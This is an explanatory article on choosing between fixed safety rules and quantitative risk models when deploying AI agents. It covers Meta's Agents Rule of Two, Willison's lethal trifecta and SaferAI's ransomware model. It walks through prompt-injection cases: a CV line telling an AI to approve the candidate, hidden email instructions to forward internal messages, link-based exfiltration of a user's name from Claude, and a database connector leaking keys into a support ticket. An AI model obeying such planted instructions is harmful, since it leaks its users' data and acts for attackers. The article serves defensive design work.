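# Simple safety rules and quantitative risk models in decisions to deploy AI

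## Rules of thumb, risk models and the decision to deploy an AI system

Simple safety rules and quantitative risk models are two tools for deciding whether to deploy an AI system and what it may do once deployed. A simple rule gives a yes or no answer based on a few easily checked facts. A risk model estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm in numbers, so that the decision-maker can compare the total with the benefit. Engineers, doctors and bank supervisors were debating which to use long before the question arose for AI. The choice has become pressing for AI because companies now let AI agents, systems that act as well as produce text, work with real accounts and data.

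### Deployment decisions and their two errors

A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system, to widen access to it, or to give it new tools, data or autonomy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a developer can release a model gradually or restrict who may use it. Companies usually use their most advanced systems internally first, but outsiders know far less about how they decide on this internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

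Like developers, firms that use AI agents make deployment decisions. They choose which mailboxes, databases and payment systems to connect the agents to, and each new connection is another such decision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical firm that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts but reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow, inherits all the agent's permissions and approves payments without setting off an alert.

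Governments also make deployment decisions. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. By 1 July the White House had cleared both models after a cyber review, and access had been restored (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

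That dispute shows the two ways a deployment decision can go wrong. A false release deploys a system that does more harm than good, and a false refusal holds back a system whose benefits would have outweighed its harm. The government acted to prevent a false release, and Anthropic's reply in effect accused it of a false refusal. False refusals are harder to notice because they only leave work undone, while a false release may cause an incident that somebody investigates.

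A deployment rule or risk model can prevent every harmful deployment by blocking all deployments, but it then blocks the useful ones too. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies the same trade-off on a smaller scale, in an automated system that generates answers, checks them and decides whether to release one. With a strict setting, the paper's method made no false releases on the tasks the system could not solve, and released an answer on 77% of those it could. A looser setting raised the 77% to 99%, but made false releases on about 7% of the tasks the system could not solve. A clean accident record is therefore weak evidence for a rule or model unless one also knows which systems it kept out of use.

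### Heuristics, risk models and uncertainty

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a short decision rule that uses a few facts, ignores the rest and needs no probability estimate. A well-known example is satisficing, described by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a person sets a minimum standard, looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. The psychologists Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, define heuristics as tools whose decisions are "accurate and robust under conditions of uncertainty". This definition excludes rules of thumb that work badly, though they are heuristics too. Neth and Gigerenzer concede that experiments are needed to determine whether a shortcut reduces accuracy. An older school in psychology, which goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, treats heuristics mainly as a source of systematic error.

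A risk model is an explicit calculation of how likely harms are and how large they would be. The simplest form multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds the results to get the expected loss. Engineers who run dangerous plants use a more elaborate form, probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events, assigns a probability to each and combines them. The probabilities may come from accident records, tests, or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists.

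For AI systems, much of the work is getting those inputs before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave in use by having it continue the openings of earlier conversations. The estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately difficult test prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content, but they were still rough. Even if the replay had reproduced the real working environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and the paper warns against relying too heavily on the method in its present form.

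Whether such numbers can be trusted depends on whether the decision involves risk or uncertainty, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities reliably, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, they do not know all the outcomes or cannot estimate their probabilities reliably. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found modern decision theory, thought that probability theory did not apply even to planning a picnic, because unexpected things can happen. Neth and Gigerenzer conclude that probability theory is the right tool for risk and heuristics for uncertainty. The study of which decision strategies suit which environments is called ecological rationality.

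Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is harder to apply in practice than to state. A firm can count the fraudulent emails it received last year, which is close to risk, but it cannot list the new tricks that people will invent next year. Most deployment decisions involve both, and how reliably a probability can be estimated is a matter of degree, so people who accept the distinction may still disagree about how to classify a given case.

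### An email agent, judged both ways

The main weakness of an agent that reads a firm's incoming mail, searches the mailbox for background and sends replies is prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from other text. Developers can make the attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that they will never eliminate it, and advises against using a language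 model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a simple email attack, in which a message contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. Criminals are already trying this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

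Now for some numbers, all of them invented. The agent faces 200 attack attempts a year. Each has a 0.5% chance of success, and each success costs the firm $50,000. The expected loss is

200 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $50,000 a year.

If the agent saves the firm $80,000 a year in staff time, it comes out $30,000 ahead on average, and the calculation favours deployment.

Losses in any one year can differ considerably from the average. If the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, the firm has no successful attacks in about 37% of years. In about 26% of years two or more succeed, and the loss of at least $100,000 exceeds the benefit. A large firm can absorb such a loss, but a small one might not want to take the risk even though the benefit exceeds the loss on average. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it again.

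The result is sensitive to the assumed 0.5% success rate. With the other numbers fixed, the agent breaks even at 0.8%, and published measurements fall on both sides of that figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.1% on Fable 5.1 for single attempts from a fixed collection of attacks. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defences they meet, succeeded against the same model in 9.26% of attempts at coding tasks, or 2.05% with extra detectors switched on. The coding test favoured the attacker, who had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 tries at each. The table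 applies some of these rates to the invented example.

| Attack success rate | Origin of the rate | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Anthropic, fixed attacks | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 0.5% | Invented for the example | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.8% | Break-even point | $80,000 | $0 |
| 2.05% | Anthropic, adaptive attacks on coding, detectors on | $205,000 | −$125,000 |
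| 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues, weakest model | $850,000 | −$770,000 |

None of these tests used this firm's mailbox, and a single attack can succeed far more often than average. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack, which outside researchers had reported to the company, that worked half the time in testing when the user made a particular request.

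Developers can also apply a rule that doesn't require these estimates. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent must be supervised by a person or another reliable check if it combines untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally or change things. The email agent reads mail from strangers, sees the whole mailbox and sends messages, so it meets all three conditions and may not run unsupervised. The result would be the same if the benefit were $8 million instead of $80,000, or if only one attack in a million succeeded.

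The calculation favors deploying the agent unsupervised, which the rule does not allow. They conflict partly because the example compared only two options, and a risk model can't assess an option that nobody included. The rule supplies a third option, which is to have an employee approve outgoing mail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this employee costs $20,000 a year and catches nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected loss falls to $5,000 and the firm ends up $55,000 ahead, compared with $30,000 if the agent runs unsupervised. The calculation now favors an option that the rule allows. The conflict returns if the employee costs more than $45,000 or approves messages without reading them, a failure that Meta itself mentions.

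### Where the two tools overlap

The break-even point in the example can become a rule against deploying this agent if its tested attack success rate is above 0.8%. Applying the rule requires only a test result, but the rule does not show the probabilities and dollar amounts used to choose the threshold.

Many of the limits in AI policy are thresholds of this sort, based on different quantities. A compute threshold applies when training a model took more than a given amount of calculation. A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Ziosi and colleagues find that leading developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability or expected size of harm, so applying it requires a risk estimate. Compute and capability thresholds can be applied without one, but someone had to judge beforehand that models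 past the threshold were dangerous enough to matter, and may have used a risk model to do so.

A points score is harder still to classify. In the heuristic called tallying, the decision-maker counts the facts that favour an option and gives each the same weight. Meta's rule is a tally of three items that requires supervision when all three are present. If the items are given different weights, fitted to records of past attacks, the tally becomes a small statistical model that a clerk can still apply by adding up points. European regulators don't draw a sharp line between rules of thumb and risk models either. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a risk estimate in the form of a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of euros.

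Ordinary advice mixes rules of thumb with risk models without making this explicit. The Australian guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. Both instructions are worded as fixed rules, but someone has to assess the risk to know which tasks are low-risk. Risk models can also depend on rules of thumb. An analyst who leaves out every harm that is too hard to quantify is following one, and sometimes a poor one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can openly draw on both approaches, with fixed restrictions in one part and probability estimates in another.

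Rules and risk models still differ in who weighs harms and benefits, and when. Whoever writes a rule weighs them in advance for a whole class of systems, so the person deciding whether to deploy a particular system only checks facts. If that person uses a risk model instead, they weigh the harms and benefits of that system themselves. Their decision can then fit the case better, but there is also more room for error and wishful estimates.

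### Three positions

Some people argue that deployment decisions should rest mainly on short, fixed rules because the probabilities used in risk models are mostly guesses. Others prefer risk models, arguing that rules that ignore probability and benefit will forbid useful systems and allow harmful ones that the rules' authors did not foresee. A third group would combine the two, for instance by using models to set thresholds and fixed rules to limit what any single estimate can justify. These groups disagree on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer: whether simple rules or complex models predict better in new cases; whether people follow rules when they are busy or under pressure; whether anyone can estimate the probability of a rare disaster before release; how attackers affect the reliability of estimates and rules; and how developers and regulated firms with money at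 stake manipulate both to their advantage.

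## The case for short fixed rules

People who want short fixed rules for AI agents often start from a precedent in browser security, *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under this rule, a piece of code may combine no more than two of three conditions: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Inputs count as untrustworthy unless their format is extremely simple or Chromium can prove cryptographically that they come from a trusted company. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. Code has high privilege when it can do roughly what the user can do, with all of the user's data and accounts.

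Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that handles input from unverified sources, is written in an unsafe language, and runs outside a sandbox (a walled-off process with few powers). A developer who wants Chrome to open a new image format can write the decoder in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox, or accept images only from a verified source. Nobody has to estimate how many bugs the decoder contains or how likely attackers are to find them.

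The team justifies its choice of conditions with numbers. A Microsoft engineer had found that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities that security updates address each year. In Chromium, as of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of all but about five of 130 public critical-severity bugs. The team used those counts to decide which combination to forbid, and developers who follow the rule don't have to repeat the analysis.

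### From the lethal trifecta to the Agents Rule of Two

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison set out a three-part test for AI agents in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warned that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click counts as external communication, because the address can contain stolen data. A single tool may provide all three. For example, GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could publish what it found.

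Willison's test covers only theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete records or send a payment doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025 and inspired by both Chromium and Willison, widens the test to include such attacks. Meta wants developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
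- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (alter files, records or bookings, for example) or communicate externally.

That leaves three permitted pairs, and Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each.

| Pair | Example | Restriction on the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the customer's private details | C: the customer confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot open web addresses it has made up itself |
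| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms on any website | B: the browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | A: a filter checks who wrote each piece of material before the agent sees it |

The travel assistant still makes bookings, so it still partly has property C. Meta treats a property as dealt with once a strong enough control restricts it. This makes the rule easier to comply with, but somebody has to judge whether the control is strong enough.

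When a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires at least supervision, either by a person who approves the agent's actions or by "another reliable means of validation". A developer can also split the task by starting a new session, which clears the context window (the text the model is working from) along with any instructions planted in it.

An agent may also change pairs partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web with A and C, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems, which leaves it with A and B. The switch has to be one-way because the text from the web is still in the context window. If the developer turned communication back on, an instruction planted in that text could make the agent read the internal systems and send out what it found.

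Meta's rule is harder to apply to agents that keep notes between sessions. One security commentator who welcomed the rule asked whether property C covers changes to those notes. If it doesn't, an attacker could plant an instruction in them during a session when the agent has no sensitive access, and the agent could read it in a later session when it does.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or milder results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A design can satisfy the rule and still fail, and Meta wants developers to use the rule alongside ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

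### Arguments for rules of this kind

An engineer can apply Meta's rule without knowing how often attacks succeed. The calculation for the email agent depends on that rate, and its result changed from a profit to a heavy loss within the range of published rates. Willison doubts that anyone can rely on a measured rate, since an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways. He also holds that a defence that stops 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

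**Limits on the system itself.** A model trained to ignore planted instructions will still sometimes obey them. But if it has no means of sending messages, an attacker who fools it still cannot make it send one. Anthropic's engineers similarly distinguish supervising what an agent does from restricting what it can do. They have put most of their effort into restrictions, such as sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic, reasoning that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks.

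Restrictions can also have gaps, as an example in Willison's 2026 posts on the lethal trifecta shows. Anthropic had limited which web addresses its Claude chat app could open, to prevent attackers from getting the app to leak private data by putting it in an address and visiting that address. But the app could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions telling Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the app from following such links, which blocked this attack however an attacker words the request, whereas training a model to resist the trick would only have made it less likely to work.

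Short fixed rules are easy to remember. In the series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison says he spent several years looking for clear ways to explain prompt injection to developers and had the most success with the trifecta. He later described Meta's rule as a step forward "purely as a communication tool", in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News reproduced by the site frontpage. Applying the rule only requires counting to three, so a developer can do it without a specialist while sketching a design, when changes are still easy to make.

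However, rules tend to get longer with use. Chromium's document now includes exceptions for one data format and one text-search library, a list of data types that developers may treat as safe, and several paragraphs on when unsafe code is acceptable inside a safe language. Developers can remember the rule but have to look up the exceptions.

**Outsiders can check whether a system follows a short rule.** Willison's 2025 posts on the trifecta include the case of Supabase, a database company whose connector lets AI coding assistants work with a customer's data. Researchers at General Analysis pointed out that an assistant using the connector could read the whole database, including secret keys, read support messages from the public, and write to the database. An attacker could therefore send a support message telling the assistant to copy the keys into the same support ticket, where the attacker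 would see them. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which prevents the assistant from writing the keys to the ticket. Anyone with a list of the connector's permissions could have made the same check as the researchers. To check an estimate of expected loss, an outsider would need the firm's attack records, test results and assumptions.

Outsiders may still disagree about how to classify the facts. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant asked whether a firm's own customer database counts as trusted. Willison answered that anything an attacker could fill in is untrusted. The participant pointed out that the database would then become untrusted as soon as the firm stored an outside email in it, though most firms consider it their most reliable source.

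A fixed rule is harder to argue away than an estimated probability, because a developer with a deadline can usually find a reason to lower the estimate but will find it harder to deny that an agent reads incoming mail. Chromium's security team admits that insisting on the Rule of 2 is preventing developers from shipping features. That is a real drawback, and some of those features may have been safe, but it also shows that the team enforces the rule when people want something else. Enforcement is weaker for old code. Chrome's networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles a great deal of untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The team's first priority is to prevent new violations while it works through the old ones.

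### Rules for people who may be wrong

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, makes a more general version of the argument about pressure in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that someone who always picks the action that seems likely to have the best consequences relies on a picture of the world that may be mistaken, and on judgement that colleagues, self-interest or deliberate manipulation may have distorted. He notes that people had plausible arguments about consequences both for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bomb on Japan. He would rather follow principles that hold up across many possible worlds, "including worlds in which you are wrong".

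Suppose the firm using the email agent believes that 0.5% of attacks succeed. On the same invented assumptions as before, having an employee approve the agent's outgoing mail, rather than letting it run alone, leaves the firm $11,000 a year worse off if the true rate is 0.1%, but $745,000 a year better off if it is 8.5%. A firm that distrusts its own estimate therefore has good reason to follow the rule. This comparison is itself a small risk model, but it needs only a rough range for the success rate.

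Saunders traces these ideas to an argument inside OpenAI while the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The framework sorts the dangers of AI systems into levels, and "Critical" covers those that could threaten humanity as a whole. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical. When this came up, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine a situation where OpenAI would want to deploy such a system.

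A company is under pressure to release a system when the system is ready and a competitor is close behind. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release systems at the High or Critical risk level unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. An executive who wanted to release a Critical system would then have to argue for breaking a promise, and other people could object on that ground without having to win an argument about probabilities. Saunders was still uneasy, because the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the safety advisers. The commitment protects much less if the person under the most pressure to release a system also decides whether it has been met.

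Saunders's principles only partly support doing without risk models. One of them requires "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" before anyone imposes a significant risk on others. He thinks benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be if the people doing the calculation were confident they had not made a tenfold error. He would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low however useful the system is, but he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to produce one and expects that decision-makers will have to weigh risks against benefits. His principles specify how they should do this and who should review it.

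### The gap in Meta's rule

The main objection to the Agents Rule of Two concerns agents that read untrusted material (property A) and can change things (property C). Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule a great deal when it came out, but soon updated his post to say that "safe" was the wrong word, because an agent with A and C may do harm even without access to private data. He also saw no neat fix, since an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

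Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the rule, replied on Hacker News that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg called the rule a "minimum bar" for preventing the most serious effects of prompt injection and said it was never meant to describe a sufficient level of security.

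This answers much of the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because an engineer now has to decide which systems matter. That is closer to assessing a risk than to checking a fact. Ayzenberg's definition is also limited to the agent's user. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so an attacker who took it over might flood other people's sites with spam without affecting anything the user cares about. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address.

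If the rule is a minimum bar, a firm can use it to deny an agent independence but needs other grounds for granting it. Some participants in the Hacker News discussion thought the rule was too restrictive. One argued that much of the value of language models for the general public depends on having all three properties, and that a person approving every action would either slow the work down or approve everything without checking. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, particularly background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is studying whether other AI systems could approve actions instead.

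### Adoption in 2026

Meta does not appear to have published a revised version of its rule in 2026, but several companies have adopted parts of the same approach. In June, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests to make it harder for an attacker to obtain private data through planted instructions. The instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief said the setting was for people at elevated risk and reduced some functionality, and Willison took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect strongly against a determined attacker. The same month, the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, suggested that firms deploying agents use sandboxes and least-privilege access, though alongside monitoring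 and other controls.

Meta released its own personal agent, Muse, in September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a built-in browser that the user can see. A separate machine can limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it doesn't by itself remove any of the rule's three properties.

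The rule can also change as people pass it on. The Neuron's newsletter *meta bought a social network run by bots* describes a rule of two that it says the chipmaker NVIDIA uses internally. Under this version, an agent may read files, access the internet or execute code, but only two of these at a time. It could therefore read private files and use the internet. Internet access can bring in untrusted content and also carry data out, so this permitted pair may contain Willison's entire trifecta.

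Anthropic, by contrast, made auto mode the default in most plans for its coding tool Claude Code in August. In this mode, an AI classifier decides whether to allow an agent's actions. The company cited an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded, and an employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, he agreed with another researcher that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

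Meta intends its rule to apply only until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. To judge whether Anthropic or any other developer has reached that point, someone will have to measure how often attacks succeed and decide what rate is low enough.

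## The case for probabilistic risk models

Nuclear regulators had to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before a plant may run, and they had almost no accidents to learn from. American regulators at first argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain all radioactive material in even the worst accident, so they did not need to estimate a probability. In 1966, experts recognised that a molten core in one of the new large reactors could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very improbable, which required estimating the probability.

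### The 1975 reactor study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. When the work began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" No reactor of the kind studied had ever had such an accident, so the team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two existing plants and calculated the figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people.

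They did this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether the plant still has electric power, whether the emergency cooling starts, and whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree is a possible accident, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its likelihood. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

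A small example with invented numbers shows how the diagrams fit together. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the power supply 1 time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the fault tree gives a probability of about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

If a pipe leaks once in 100 years, and operators fail to restore the cooling in time in one case out of ten, the event tree gives

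0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.0000011 a year,

or one core-damage accident in about 900,000 years. The calculation also shows what to fix. A third pump would cut the risk by only 9%, while a backup power supply that fails 1 time in 100 would cut it by 90%.

The assumption of independence is easy to get wrong. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance mistake, the chance of losing both is about ten times higher than in the example.

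Critics attacked WASH-1400 on this point and many others. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound tools, but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. It also objected to the executive summary, which compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

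Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipes. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk, and the accident combined all three. The water supply to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. One accident couldn't show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, but it suggested that WASH-1400 had ranked the dangers better than the regulators had, even though the study had not examined a plant of that design.

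American regulators later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. At that limit, 100 reactors would average about one such event a century.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants AI developers and regulators to make the same move from qualitative argument to numbers. It argues that capability thresholds cover only the source of a risk, so a developer who measures what a model can do without estimating the resulting harm cannot know whether the safeguards reduce that harm enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's alternative in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to criminals and spies who use AI in cyberattacks.

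The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. With advice from four security experts, SaferAI chose nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It favoured common and realistic attacks and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine scenarios are a poor guide to how often AI helps attackers in general.

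SaferAI's most fully developed scenario is a ransomware attack. A gang of about ten people, with about $1 million in resources, breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock the systems and keep the data private.

Next, the analysts break the scenario into factors they can estimate separately. Expected yearly damage is the number of gangs, times the number of attacks each gang attempts in a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a successful attack. An attack involves several steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. It succeeds only if every step does, so the analysts estimate the probability of each step, given that the gang has completed the one before, and multiply these probabilities together.

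The third step is to set a baseline without AI. SaferAI drew it from police and industry reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One outside expert reviewed the baseline.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
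| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding valuable files and machines | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 60–90% |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
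| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

Multiplying the nine percentages gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ransom and recovery come to about $0.8 million, so the baseline damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs depend on uncertain assumptions. SaferAI reached its figure of ten gangs by assuming that there were about 700 affiliates (individuals or teams that rent ransomware from its makers) and that 200 of these were teams of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those teams attacked firms like this one, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that group got in through software flaws. The total would be about $10 million with one gang instead of ten, and about $400 million with forty.

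The estimate of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher results already assumed a success rate of about 10%, so an error in that rate affects both the number of attempts and the success rate in the model. As a rough check, SaferAI scaled the gangs' ransom income up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. That makes the ransom part of the baseline plausible, but the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which are four-fifths of the total damage.

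The fourth step is to find measurements that indicate how much an AI system would help the attackers. SaferAI considered more than 20 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has tasks based on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. These tasks sometimes match the attackers' work only loosely. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for example, so SaferAI linked success at extortion to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks might give some indication of how well a gang encrypts its victim's files.

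Specialists then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty. A set included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and estimated everything again. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting events, ran the workshop. One scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

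Since SaferAI lacked the resources to do this nine times, it also simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

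In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and combines the values into a yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a spread of possible losses, from which a decision-maker can find the chance that damage exceeds a given sum. Because each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, a pessimist's high figures are combined with each other and not with other experts' lower ones, so the spread reflects the experts' differences of opinion.

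### What the ransomware model found

SaferAI compared three levels of AI capability. The dollar figures it published for the two levels with AI come from the simulated experts.

| AI available to the attackers | Most likely yearly damage | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102 million (simple multiplication) | not given |
| Best agents of late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million–$1.7 billion |
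| An agent able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

Murray and colleagues found that average damage rose with the AI of 2025, even though the first two rows look almost the same. Those rows aren't directly comparable, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the other figures are the peaks of lopsided distributions with a long tail of very large losses.

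The nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A regulator whose limit fell between the two sets of estimates would reach opposite decisions depending on which set it used. The comparison doesn't show which set is more accurate, and SaferAI advises against using any of its exact figures for decisions yet.

The nine experts' estimates became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI improved, allowing for more extreme losses. The experts could draw on experience of what current AI systems do, but had to guess what a much stronger one would mean for crime. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern. SaferAI's scale also has an upper limit, because once an AI system can solve every task in both benchmarks, its scores no longer distinguish it from a more capable one.

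The model also shows where attacks tend to fail. SaferAI measures this with the logarithm of each step's probability, so that a step that always succeeds counts for nothing and an unlikely one counts for a lot:

share of step *t* = log(1/*p*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ the sum of log(1/*p*) over all steps.

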